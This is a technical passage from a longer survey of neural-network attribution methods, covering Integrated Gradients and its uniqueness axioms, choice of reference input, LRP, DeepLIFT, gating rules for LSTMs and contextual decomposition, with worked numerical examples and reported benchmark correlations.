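The gradient violates sensitivity, as the flat region showed. It does satisfy implementation invariance, because slopes depend only on the function, and Integrated Gradients inherits this. Consider two networks:

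ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

Their internal values differ when x1 is below 1, but both networks then output zero, so their scores are always equal. At (3, 1), Integrated Gradients attributes 1.5 to x1 and −0.5 to x2 in both. Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP and DeepLIFT, two methods that pass the score backwards through the layers, give different attributions for the two networks. They consider this a defect because training could arrive at either set of weights by chance. One can object that faithfulness concerns what a network computes, and that two networks may compute the same output by different steps. Implementation invariance is the right requirement for explaining how the output depends on the input, but not for explaining the steps.

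### Is it the only method?

The original paper went further and claimed that the axioms single out Integrated Gradients. The argument starts from path methods, which may follow any route γ from x′ to x:

a_i = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i(γ(α)) · γ_i′(α) dα

Completeness holds for every path, by the same proof, but how the total is divided between the inputs depends on the path. For x1·x2 and a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) along which neither input decreases, Lerma and Lucas show that x1 receives the area under the path and x2 the area above it. The straight line gives each input half of the total. A path that raises x1 first and then x2 gives everything to x2.

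Sundararajan and colleagues made two claims that are false as stated. The first is that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, and the second is that the straight line is the only single path that preserves symmetry.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) used a theorem by Eric Friedman about sharing the cost of a project to argue that only path methods satisfy four axioms. Friedman's theorem assumes that costs never fall when somebody demands more and that nobody pays a negative share, but a network's score can fall as an input grows. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the theorem therefore doesn't carry over to networks. Its counterexample is a path method whose route doubles back. For example,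 take the function x1·x2 and a route from (0, 0) to (1, 0) that goes up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down again. Then x1 receives 1 and x2 receives −1, although x2 ends where it started. This method satisfies all four axioms but lies outside Friedman's class, which contains only path methods whose routes never turn back and averages of those methods.

To exclude it, they added a requirement called non-decreasing positivity, under which no input receives a negative contribution if the score never falls as the inputs move from x′ towards x. Together with completeness, linearity and dummy, this leaves exactly Friedman's class. That class is still large and includes the Shapley value, which averages over all the routes that change one input at a time.

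The symmetry claim fails because the axiom applies only when two inputs have equal values at both the start and the end of the path. Lerma and Lucas constructed a rule that uses the straight line in those cases and a curve in others. They admit that the rule is artificial and see no reason to prefer it to straight lines.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then restored uniqueness with other axioms. They proved that Integrated Gradients is the only method in each of these groups:

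- Methods with a single route that never turns back, if they satisfy symmetry and affine scale invariance. The latter means that converting an input from Fahrenheit to Celsius, say, leaves the attributions unchanged.
- Methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality. Proportionality means that when the score depends only on the sum of the inputs and the reference input is zero, each contribution is proportional to the size of the input.
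- Methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetric monotonicity, under which an input with a steeper slope everywhere between x′ and x gets at least as much credit per unit of change. For networks with ReLUs, they add non-decreasing positivity or adapt the monotonicity axiom to functions with kinks.
- Methods for smooth functions that divide a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, and whose attributions for ever closer polynomial approximations approach those for the function itself.

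These proofs are sound, but they support the method only as far as one accepts the added axioms. Anyone who thinks that two sufficient inputs deserve equal credit will reject proportionality, which gives the ¼ and ¾ in the two-input network at (1, 3). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn say that proportionality seems more natural for sharing costs than for explaining models, and they doubt that a single best method exists. The rule about exponents comes close to assuming the result. All four results also take the reference input as given, although in practice that choice can matter as much as the choice of method.

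### Which reference input?

The factor x_i − x′_i is zero for any input that equals its reference value, so black pixels get a contribution of 0 when the reference input is black. Lundstrom and colleagues note that this happens even when the network recognises a blackbird by its colour. A white reference input has the same effect on white pixels. If the reference input for the two-input network is (1, 1), there is no change to explain, and both contributions are 0.

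Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a reference input that scores close to zero and contains no signal. A low score alone isn't enough, because a picture of a microscope with a tiny, carefully designed alteration can also score zero for "elephant", and the attributions would then partly reflect the alteration. For text they use zero vectors, which don't correspond to any actual word. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so zero is the limiting case of unimportance.

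Some fields offer a better reference input than all zeros. Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, explain a network that infers physical activity from heart signals. They use a resting recording as the reference input, because a signal of all zeros corresponds to no normal state of the heart and cardiologists compare a recording with one taken at rest. If the heartbeats in the resting recording are out of step with those in the recording being explained, the differences reflect timing instead of exertion. Getnet and colleagues therefore shift the resting signal within one heartbeat to the position where the two recordings match best.

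When no single reference input is convincing, one can average the attributions over several. The contributions then add up to f(x) minus the average score of the reference inputs. For the two-input network, averaging over black and white references gives ¼ to each input, for a total of ½. Expected Gradients, proposed by Erion and colleagues, draws the reference inputs from the training data. If the four black-and-white pairs are equally common, each input gets ⅛, because only the all-black pair scores below 1. The total of ¼ is correct if the question is why this input scores above average, but a user who expects the contributions to add up to the score itself may find it confusing.

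Averaging over several reference inputs multiplies the number of gradients to compute. In a comparison of methods, *FRInGe* (2026) uses eight reference inputs with 16 steps each, or 128 gradients per image. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) proposes drawing the reference inputs from the path itself. If they are spread evenly along the path, the average reduces to a single integral in which the slope at position α has weight α, because that slope counts only for the fraction α of reference inputs that lie before it. But this gives most weight to slopes near x, where saturation is most likely. In the two-input network, each contribution falls from ½ to ⅛.

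### Noise along the path

Adding up many gradients doesn't remove their noise, and the path may pass through out-of-distribution inputs, such as a photograph at 5% brightness. The August 2026 study *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* raises the same problem for models of physical systems. Even if both endpoints are possible states, the states between them may not be, and the gradients there can show sensitivities that the model doesn't have on realistic data. If the reference input is an average state, the system may never reach that state either.

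The attributions can also be unstable. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that in networks with ReLUs, there may be no limit on how much the attributions change relative to a small change in the input. In *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019), Chen, Wu and colleagues slightly altered a photograph of a windflower to disturb the attributions without changing the predicted class. Only one of the 1,000 pixels with the highest attributions was still in the top 1,000 afterwards. When they retrained the network with a penalty on changes in the attributions, about 600 stayed. They changed the network and not the attribution method, so at least part of the instability came from the network. If a network's output changes erratically with its input, faithful attributions may have to be erratic too.

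Other researchers change the path. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) moves the inputs with the smallest slopes first, to avoid regions where noise accumulates. It preserves symmetry as long as the path keeps symmetric inputs equal at every step, but linearity no longer holds in general because the path depends on the network. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a blurred copy of the image and sharpens it. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) also adds coarse structure before detail, but takes the order from a singular value decomposition, which breaks an image into simple patterns ranked by strength.

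A path can also stay close to realistic images by running through a generative model. But in the version that *FRInGe* tests, the path ends at the generative model's reconstruction of the photograph, so the attributions explain the score of a slightly different image.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) keeps the path unchanged and focuses on how to divide each step's change in score among the inputs. Its general formula gives every input a non-negative weight at each step, with weights that add up to 1. Weights proportional to the slopes only approximate Integrated Gradients, because real slopes can have opposite signs. The existing method Important Direction Gradient Integration uses weights proportional to the squared slopes, which suppresses inputs with small, possibly noisy slopes. Completeness still holds, because each step's change is fully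 divided. But squaring the slopes can give wrong contributions even for a linear function, where the correct ones are clear. For 2·x1 + x2 at (1, 1), with a zero reference input, the weights are 4/5 and 1/5, so the contributions are 2.4 and 0.6 instead of 2 and 1.

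## Passing the output backwards with LRP and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, needs only one backward pass per prediction, while Integrated Gradients needs many. LRP starts with the score and divides it among the neurons of each layer in turn, from the output down to the inputs.

A neuron's relevance is its share of the target score, f(x). The output neuron for the target class starts with the whole score, and the other output neurons start with zero. Each neuron then passes its relevance back to the neurons that feed it, and a neuron that feeds several others adds up what it receives from them. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) compares this to the conservation of electric charge, because the relevance that flows into a neuron must flow out again. If none is lost on the way, the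 relevances of the inputs add up to f(x).

Conservation alone doesn't say how a neuron should divide its relevance. The simplest answer is in proportion to the parts of its weighted sum. If neuron k computes z_k = Σ a_j w_jk + b_k, where a_j is the output of neuron j in the layer below, then neuron j receives

R_j = Σ_k [ a_j w_jk / (z_k + ε · sign(z_k)) ] · R_k

This is the ε-rule. The small positive number ε, called the stabiliser, keeps the denominator away from zero. A ReLU has only one input, so relevance passes through it unchanged.

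This example works through one layer with ε = 0. Two lower neurons, with outputs 2 and 1, feed two upper neurons, A and B, with relevances 8 and 2.

| | From A, where z = 2·2 − 1·1 + 1 = 4 | From B, where z = 1·2 + 2·1 = 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower neuron 1 | 4/4 · 8 = 8 | 2/4 · 2 = 1 | 9 |
| Lower neuron 2 | −1/4 · 8 = −2 | 2/4 · 2 = 1 | −1 |
| Bias | 1/4 · 8 = 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 8 | 2 | 10 |

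### Where relevance gets lost

The bias of A receives 2 of the 10 units of relevance. A bias has no inputs, so these units never reach the input layer. The stabiliser also absorbs some relevance. With ε = 1, both denominators rise from 4 to 5, the column of totals becomes 7.2, −0.8 and 1.6, and 2 units are lost.

The stabiliser matters most when the parts of a sum nearly cancel. If a neuron with a relevance of 1 has parts of 10 and −9.9, then z = 0.1, and without a stabiliser the two parts receive 100 and −99. With a stabiliser of ε = 0.1, they receive 50 and −49.5, and half of the neuron's relevance is lost. A larger ε therefore gives less extreme attributions, but they account for less of the score.

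Biases can also inflate an attribution. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single ReLU with weight 1 and bias −10. At x = 9.9, the output is 0 and x receives no attribution. Increasing x to 10.1 raises the output to only 0.1, but the ε-rule with ε = 0 then attributes 10.1 to x and −10 to the bias.

In the two-input network f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), LRP gives both inputs a relevance of 0 at (1, 1). The hidden neuron outputs 0 there, so the output neuron's sum is −1·0 + 1, and the output bias receives the full relevance of 1. Leaving the bias out of the denominator makes the division 0/0. Adding a stabiliser avoids this, but the inputs still get 0.

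Before saturation, the rule gives sensible attributions. At (¼, ¼), the score is ½ and each input receives ¼. The output bias receives 1 and the hidden bias receives −1, so they cancel.

### When LRP equals gradient × input

These are the same attributions that gradient × input gives. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, proved that this is no coincidence. Suppose that the relevance of every neuron k in some layer equals a_k · ∂f/∂a_k. This is true at the output, where the relevance is f and the slope of f with respect to itself is 1. With ε = 0 and the bias in the denominator, the layer below receives

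R_j = a_j · Σ_k w_jk · (a_k / z_k) · ∂f/∂a_k

For a ReLU, a_k/z_k is 1 if z_k is positive and 0 if it is negative, which is the ReLU's slope. The sum is then the chain rule for ∂f/∂a_j, so R_j = a_j · ∂f/∂a_j, and the same argument applies to each layer down to the inputs. The result also holds for max-pooling, because LRP passes all the relevance to the largest value, which is the only one with a non-zero slope.

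The two methods are therefore equal if ε = 0, the denominators include the biases, the same rule applies at every layer, and ReLU and max-pooling are the only nonlinearities. The 2016 paper states the result for all piecewise linear activations, which is slightly too broad. For example, a unit that clips its output at 1 has a slope of 0 at z = 2, while a/z is ½.

More generally, Ancona and colleagues showed that for any network without products of activations, LRP with a negligible ε is gradient × input with each nonlinearity's slope replaced by the ratio of its output to its input z. Because tanh is 0 at z = 0, its ratio is the average slope between 0 and z. At z = 2 the ratio is 0.48 and the slope is only 0.07, so LRP can carry relevance through a saturated tanh where the gradient nearly vanishes. The sigmoid is ½ at z = 0, so its ratio is not an average slope. At z = 0.01 the ratio is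 about 50, although the slope never exceeds ¼. Ancona and colleagues found that the ε-rule failed to give meaningful attributions in networks with sigmoids, and they suspect that these huge ratios concentrate the relevance on a few inputs.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

Proportional division is only a rule of thumb, and LRP's developers looked for a principle behind it. Deep Taylor decomposition treats the relevance of a single neuron as a function of the neurons below it. As Samek and colleagues explain, one first assumes that

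R_k = c_k · max(0, Σ a_j w_jk + b_k)

with c_k a positive constant. Then one looks for a root, a nearby set of lower activations ã at which this relevance is almost zero. A first-order Taylor expansion around the root approximates R_k by a sum of terms, one for each lower neuron, and each term is the slope times a_j − ã_j. These terms become the relevances to pass down.

One way to reach a root is to shrink all the inputs with positive weights by the same fraction. For ReLU layers with non-negative inputs, this leads to the z⁺-rule, which divides the relevance in proportion to the positive parts a_j w_jk⁺ and ignores negative weights and biases. In the layer above, A gives all 8 units to lower neuron 1, B again gives 1 to each, and the totals are 9 and 1. The bias receives no relevance, and none of the relevances are negative. Continuing downwards requires treating the new relevances as activations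 times constants too, which holds only approximately.

The choice of root plays the same role here as the choice of reference input in Integrated Gradients. Different roots give different rules, so the expansion doesn't make any one rule correct for every purpose. The z⁺-rule also can't produce negative relevance, so it leaves out evidence against a class. In the two-input network, the output neuron's only weight is negative, so the rule has no positive contributions to share relevance among. Samek and colleagues acknowledge that no single rule suits all models, and users often choose different rules for different layers of an image network.

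### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, also works backwards through the layers, but it divides up the difference between the network's output on the actual input and its output on a reference input. It first runs the network on the reference input and records every neuron's output, called its reference activation, then runs the network on the actual input. For each neuron t, Δt is the activation on the actual input minus the reference activation, and the contributions of the neurons that feed t must add up to Δt. Biases are the same in both runs, so they cancel and receive no share of Δt.

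The multiplier from neuron x to neuron t is the contribution of x divided by Δx. It resembles a slope, but it covers the whole step from the reference activation instead of an infinitely small one. Multipliers combine by a chain rule like the one for gradients:

m(x_i → t) = Σ_j m(x_i → y_j) · m(y_j → t)

where the y_j are the neurons in between. In a weighted sum, the multiplier is simply the weight. For a nonlinearity y = g(x), the Rescale rule sets it to Δy/Δx, or to the ordinary slope if Δx is close to zero.

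For the two-input network with reference input (0, 0), we get:

| | At (0, 0) | At (1, 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neuron before the ReLU | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Hidden neuron after the ReLU | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Output | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The ReLU's multiplier is −1/−2 = ½. The multipliers along the path from each input to the output are −1, ½ and −1, and their product is ½. Each input has changed by 1, so each receives ½. DeepLIFT also avoids the earlier problem with the single ReLU with bias −10. At x = 10.1, with a reference input of zero, it assigns x 0.1, which is the neuron's output.

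Integrated Gradients gave the same ½ and ½. Ancona and colleagues describe DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule as a fast approximation to it. Integrated Gradients averages the slope of the whole network along the path, while DeepLIFT averages the slope of each nonlinearity separately and multiplies the averages. The results are identical for a single ReLU but can differ in deeper networks, because the average of a product is not generally the product of the averages. Ancona and colleagues still found a very high correlation between the two methods on most networks without multiplicative interactions.

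The Rescale rule works poorly when inputs cancel inside a neuron. For example, min(x1, x2) can be computed as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). The ReLU outputs 0 at both the input (1, 3) and the reference (0, 0), so its multiplier is 0. All the credit therefore goes to x1, as with Integrated Gradients.

The RevealCancel rule treats the upward and downward pushes on a neuron separately. Here x1 pushes the ReLU's input up by 1 and x2 pushes it down by 3. The upward push raises the ReLU's output by 1 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added second, so it contributes ½ on average. The downward push lowers the output by 0 if it is added first and by 1 if it is added second, so it contributes −½ on average. The minimum is x1 minus the ReLU's output, so x1 gets 1 − ½ = ½ and x2 gets ½, which are their Shapley values. RevealCancel needs very little computation because it computes Shapley values for only two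 players at each neuron, the total upward push and the total downward push.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules on artificial DNA sequences in which they had placed binding patterns for the proteins GATA1 and TAL1. One output of their network detected whether both patterns were present, a task that resembles taking a minimum. Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes gave a clear TAL1 pattern a total score of zero or less, but RevealCancel never did. However, RevealCancel can also give inputs credit for pushing on a neuron that never became active. Using it throughout the network produced noisier attributions than using it only in the fully connected layer, with Rescale in the convolutional layers. On handwritten digits, by contrast, replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in various layers made the results worse, so the choice of rules had to suit the network.

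### Gates and other products

None of these rules covers the case where a network multiplies two activations. In an LSTM, for example, a gate sigm(z_g) multiplies a signal, often tanh(z_s). Gradient × input assigns the whole product to each factor and so counts it twice. Ancona and colleagues show that DeepLIFT loses completeness in the same way if it uses ordinary gradients for products. In their example, ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2), the score rises from 0 to 2 at (3, 1), but each input receives 2, for a total of 4.

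Arras and colleagues compare four ways for LRP to divide the relevance of a product. The last two columns show the result for a product with a relevance of 1, where z_g = −2 and z_s = 1.5.

| Rule | Share of the gate | Gate | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-all | none | 0 | 1 |
| LRP-prop | z_g / (z_g + z_s) | 4 | −3 |
| LRP-abs | \|z_g\| / (\|z_g\| + \|z_s\|) | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| LRP-half | one half | 0.5 | 0.5 |

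LRP-prop copies the ε-rule, but z_g and z_s are not parts of a sum, so there is little reason for the shares to depend on their total. When z_g and z_s have opposite signs, the shares can become very large. LRP-abs avoids this, but it gives no relevance to a gate with z_g = 0, even though that gate halves the signal.

The argument for LRP-all is that a gate controls how much information passes but is not itself information. Arras and colleagues support this with Deep Taylor decomposition. They model the product's relevance as c · sigm(z_g) · tanh(z_s), with c constant. A sigmoid is never zero, so the relevance is zero only at z_s = 0. The nearest root therefore leaves the gate unchanged, so the gate's term in the Taylor expansion is zero. With tanh, the signal's term only approximates the product's relevance. For example, at z_s = 1.5 it contains 1.5 where the product contains tanh(1.5) =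 0.91. The match is exact if the signal uses a ReLU or no nonlinearity.

The gate still affects the attributions under LRP-all, because a nearly closed gate makes the product small, and a small product gets a small share of the credit when the network adds it to the memory. But the gate's value also depends on the input, and LRP-all gives no credit to a word that influences the prediction only by closing a gate. Tests with known answers are needed to measure how well the four rules work in practice.

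At each step, an LSTM multiplies its memory by a forget gate and adds a new product. With LRP-all, a product's relevance is proportional to its value times all the later forget gates. If every forget gate is 0.9, a product from 20 steps ago receives about 12% as much relevance as an equal product added now. This is reasonable, since only that fraction of it is still in the memory. Arras and colleagues also designed LSTMs that are easier to explain, with the forget gate fixed at 1, no negative additions to the memory and no direct connection from the input to the gates. These designs require training a new network, so they don't help explain an existing one.

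In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues had proposed a DeepLIFT rule for products. It gives each factor its own change times the average of the other factor's old and new values. Suppose the gate goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and the signal from 0 to 1. The gate then receives 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.2 and the signal 1 · 0.7 = 0.7, which add up to the product's change of 0.9. These are again Shapley values. The 2017 paper nevertheless lists recurrent networks as an open question. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) reports that other researchers later combined the Rescale rule with LRP-all and got explanations about as good as LRP's.

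### Does the implementation matter?

The objection of Sundararajan and colleagues that LRP and DeepLIFT violate implementation invariance rests on the chain rule, which holds for slopes but not in general for ratios of finite differences. Their two equivalent networks, ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)), give the following attributions at (3, 1), where both score 1:

| Method | Network that subtracts 1 late | Network that subtracts 1 early |
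|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| LRP, biases left out of the denominators | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| LRP, biases in the denominators | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 |

The objection therefore applies to DeepLIFT and to some versions of LRP. With ε = 0 and the biases counted, LRP in a ReLU network equals gradient × input, which depends only on the function, but it assigns −1 of the output to the bias instead of the inputs.

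Defenders of LRP regard its dependence on the network's structure as an advantage. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee, Smith-Halverson and Millan Arias (2025) argue that LRP avoids the weaknesses of gradients and occlusion because of its "tight rooting in the model architecture". This is a fair reply if the aim is to explain the network's steps, but the architecture doesn't determine which LRP rule to use. The ε-rule and the z⁺-rule give different attributions for the same network, and at most one of them can correctly describe its steps.

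### Rules for tensor operations

LRP's reliance on structure also made it laborious to use. Existing software attached rules to whole modules, such as an attention block, so a new architecture often needed new code. Lee and colleagues' program, DynamicLRP, instead attaches rules to basic tensor operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. Deep learning software already records these operations in a graph for backpropagation, and DynamicLRP follows that graph from the output to the inputs.

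The software saves only the values needed to compute gradients. The gradient of a + b doesn't depend on a or b, so the software discards both, but DynamicLRP needs them to divide the relevance. It therefore postpones the division, a step Lee and colleagues call a promise, and continues through the graph until it finds a stored value. It then recomputes the missing numbers from that value and passes on the relevance.

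DynamicLRP has rules for 47 operations, which cover 31,464 of the 31,465 graph nodes in 15 models for images, text and audio. The exception is a weight normalisation step in a speech model. Every covered node has a rule, but that rule may not divide relevance well. In tests that remove inputs in order of relevance, DynamicLRP did slightly better than an existing LRP program on the image network VGG16 (1.77 against 1.69, where higher is better). On the language model Llama 3.2 1B, it did worse than AttnLRP, a version of LRP with special rules for attention, scoring 3.18 against 3.73 on film reviews. *autoLRP* (Alasad, 2026) also attaches rules to graph nodes, and treats a node without a rule as an error.

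Implementation matters even more when a method works at the level of single operations. DynamicLRP divides the relevance of a + b in proportion to the absolute values of a and b. For example, the sum 2 − 1 + 1 might have a relevance of 2. If the network computes it as (2 − 1) + 1, the three terms receive ⅔, ⅓ and 1. If it computes 2 + (−1 + 1), they receive 2, 0 and 0. In the first case, −1 gets positive relevance although it lowers the sum. Weighted sums inside a matrix multiplication have their own rule, which avoids this problem. But transformers also add the output of each block to its input, and DynamicLRP divides the relevance of those sums by absolute value.

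## Splitting the forward pass in recurrent networks

LRP and DeepLIFT work backwards from the output to give each input one number. Contextual decomposition instead tracks the contribution of a user-chosen word or phrase forwards through an LSTM to the target score. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) developed contextual decomposition in *Beyond Word Importance* because scores for single words don't show how an LSTM combines those words.

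At every step, the method splits the LSTM's activations into two parts:

h = β + γ

β is the part that comes from the phrase alone. γ is everything else, including whatever the phrase and the other words produce together. The two always add up to the true activation. After the last word, the target score is a weighted sum of the activations, w·h, so it splits into w·β and w·γ. The first of these is the group score of the phrase.

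### One step of the LSTM

At each word x_t, an LSTM updates a memory c and an output h:

c_t = f · c_{t−1} + i · g

h_t = o · tanh(c_t)

Here f, i and o are the forget, input and output gates, and g is the new content. Each gate is the sigmoid of a weighted sum, and g is the tanh of another. Each sum has four terms: one from the current word, one from the β of the previous output, one from its γ, and a bias.

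The tanh of a sum is not the sum of the tanhs, so Murdoch and colleagues divide it among the terms by averaging over orders, as the Shapley value does. For two terms, the contribution of y1 is

L(y1) = ½ · [tanh(y1) − tanh(0)] + ½ · [tanh(y1 + y2) − tanh(y2)]

With y1 = 1 and y2 = 2, the contributions are 0.396 and 0.599, which add up to tanh(3) = 0.995. Four terms have only 24 orders, so sampling is unnecessary. A sigmoid is ½ at zero, so in a gate that ½ must be added to the contribution of one of the terms, and the bias is the natural choice.

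Each gate is now a sum of contributions, and the next step is to multiply out the products. The table shows this for i · g in one neuron, using made-up contributions. In this example, the current word is part of the phrase, so the phrase's row and column already include its contribution.

| Input gate i | New content g: phrase, 0.5 | New content g: other words, −0.3 | New content g: bias, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
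| Phrase, 0.3 | 0.15 → β | −0.09 → γ | 0.03 → β |
| Other words, 0.2 | 0.10 → γ | −0.06 → γ | 0.02 → γ |
| Bias, 0.4 | 0.20 → β | −0.12 → γ | 0.04 → γ |

A product goes to β if both factors come from the phrase, or if one comes from the phrase and the other from a bias. Here β receives 0.38 and γ receives −0.11, which add up to 0.9 · 0.3 = 0.27. The same rule applies to f · c_{t−1}, where the old memory has only two parts, one from the phrase and one from everything else. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, count 15 such products in one memory update, five of which go to β.

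Finally, the two-term formula splits tanh(c_t), and the output gate multiplies both parts. Murdoch and colleagues leave this gate whole because splitting it didn't improve their results. But the gate depends on every word so far, so β includes some influence from outside the phrase.

### Scores for phrases

Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients can score a phrase only by adding up the scores of its words. This works poorly for a phrase like "not bad", whose effect is not the sum of the effects of its words. Contextual decomposition runs separately for each phrase, so the phrase's score can differ from that sum. For the product x1·x2 at (1, 1), it gives each input alone 0, as build-up does, but gives the pair 1. Occlusion can also score a phrase by removing it whole, but that score includes all the interactions between the phrase and the rest of the sentence.

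Subtracting the scores of a phrase's parts from the score of the whole phrase measures how the parts interact. Murdoch and colleagues did this for negations in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which contains film-review sentences with a sentiment label for each phrase. The parts were the negating words and the phrase they negate. Expressions such as "isn't a bad film" had clearly different interaction scores from those such as "isn't very interesting". With leave-one-out, the scores of the two groups overlapped around zero.

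Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, turned the same subtraction into a measure of how much two words A and B depend on each other:

DI(A, B) = ‖β_AB − (β_A + β_B)‖ / ‖β_AB‖

In an LSTM language model, this number generally fell as the words moved further apart in the sentence's syntax, even when the number of words between them was the same. Saphra and Lopez also trained LSTMs on an artificial language in which one symbol always predicts a closing symbol several positions later. Networks that had memorised the sequences between the two symbols predicted the closing symbol badly when the sequence between them was new. But the β of the opening symbol still favoured the closing symbol, so they concluded that the networks had learned the rule.

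Splitting the forward pass requires extra computation. Arras and colleagues note that scoring every word takes as many forward passes as there are words. A 20-word sentence contains 210 contiguous phrases, counting single words, so scoring them all takes 210 passes.

### Where the bias comes in the order

Murdoch and colleagues mention in a single sentence that they got better results when the bias always came first in the order. This choice strongly affects the attributions for the two-input network f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). At (1, 1), the hidden neuron adds −1 from each input and 1 from the bias.

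These three terms have six possible orders. If an input comes first, the running total never rises above zero, so the ReLU outputs 0 throughout and no term gets credit. In the two orders that start with the bias, the ReLU's output rises to 1 and the next input brings it back to 0. Averaged over all six orders, the bias contributes ⅓ and each input −1/6. The output neuron reverses the signs and adds its own bias of 1.

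| Orders | x1 | x2 | Both biases together | x1 and x2 as one phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | ½ |
| Bias first | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 |

The last column repeats the calculation with a single term of −2 for the phrase. Over all orders, the phrase scores more than its two inputs combined.

When the bias is added first, the attributions match those of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with a reference input of zeros. They start from the hidden neuron's output without any input and divide the change from that value among the inputs. When the bias is instead treated like any other term in the ordering, the inputs account for only a third of a score that rose from 0 to 1. Adding the bias first is therefore the better convention for dividing up that rise.

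Jumelet and colleagues prefer averaging over all orders. They object that always putting a bias first makes its contribution larger and independent of the other terms. In the hidden neuron here, the bias's contribution rises from ⅓ to 1. But their question was different. They wanted to know how far an LSTM language model relies on defaults stored in its biases when it chooses between singular and plural verbs. They removed every product that involved a bias and checked whether the subject's score alone still favoured the correct verb. For simple sentences with a singular subject, it did 7.7% of the time with the bias first and 69.7% of the time over all orders. For plural subjects, the figures were 65.7% and 100%.

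Their main conclusion, that the model defaults to the singular and needs evidence from the subject to choose a plural, held under both conventions. Frequency does not explain this default, since the plural verbs in the test occurred over five times as often in the training text as the singular ones. Jumelet and colleagues noticed the effect of the ordering only after reviewers had read the paper, and they published both sets of results.

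### The tests on reviews

Murdoch and colleagues compared their word scores with the coefficients of a logistic regression, which gives each word one fixed coefficient and adds them up. On SST, the regression classified 83.2% of reviews correctly, compared with 87.2% for the LSTM. If the coefficients reflect the words' importance fairly well, a good method should give the words similar scores for the LSTM. The table shows the correlations between the scores and the coefficients for SST and for Yelp reviews of businesses.

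| Method | SST | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Gradient × input | 0.38 | 0.34 |

Cell decomposition, an earlier method by Murdoch and Arthur Szlam, divides an LSTM's output among single words. It did best on Yelp, and the lead over Integrated Gradients on SST is small. Integrated Gradients was also difficult to set up. Murdoch and colleagues used a row of full stops as the reference input, rescaled the scores within each review, and dropped about 6% of the Yelp reviews because of numerical problems.

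They put more weight on phrases whose sentiment differs from their surroundings. The logistic regression's coefficient for "favorite" is in the 93rd percentile, but in "used to be my favorite" the other methods scored the word as neutral or negative. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. On SST, they also looked at long passages whose sentiment was the opposite of the whole review's. Integrated Gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive passages. Separation between positive and negative passages, measured on a scale from 0 (none) to 1, was 0.74 for contextual decomposition, 0.61 for gradient × input and 0.33 for Integrated Gradients.

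Arras and colleagues consider the logistic regression an inadequate standard because it ignores word order and context, which an LSTM can use. They also object to human labels for phrases because these ignore the rest of the sentence. "Favorite" may really support a negative prediction when it follows "used to be", so a method that shows this is not necessarily wrong. Such a method measures the word's effect in context, whereas contextual decomposition tries to isolate what the word contributes by itself.

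In *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) repeated the correlation tests with an even simpler comparison method, which runs the network on the phrase alone and uses the resulting score.

| LSTM test | Contextual decomposition | Phrase alone |
|---|---|---|
| SST words, against a linear model | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| SST phrases, against human labels | 0.47 | 0.56 |
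| Yelp words, against a linear model | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Relation extraction words, against a linear model | 0.65 | 0.58 |

Running the phrase alone reveals nothing about how the network treats it within a particular review, yet it did better in three of the four tests. High correlations are therefore weak evidence of faithfulness. In Jin and colleagues' version, leave-one-out also beat contextual decomposition on SST words, at 0.65, so the original ranking doesn't carry over to every LSTM. (Contextual decomposition later failed on the same artificial subtraction task as occlusion.)

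### Does β come from the phrase alone?

Jin and colleagues also found that β depends on the context, although it is supposed to come from the phrase alone, because the averaging formula uses the other terms to calculate it. If the phrase's term is y1 = 1, its contribution to the tanh is 0.76 when the rest contributes nothing, 0.40 when y2 = 2 and 0.48 when y2 = −2. The same word can therefore get a different β in different sentences, even though every product with the context is assigned to γ. Saphra and Lopez acknowledge this problem too, and it causes an error in the subtraction they use to measure interdependence.

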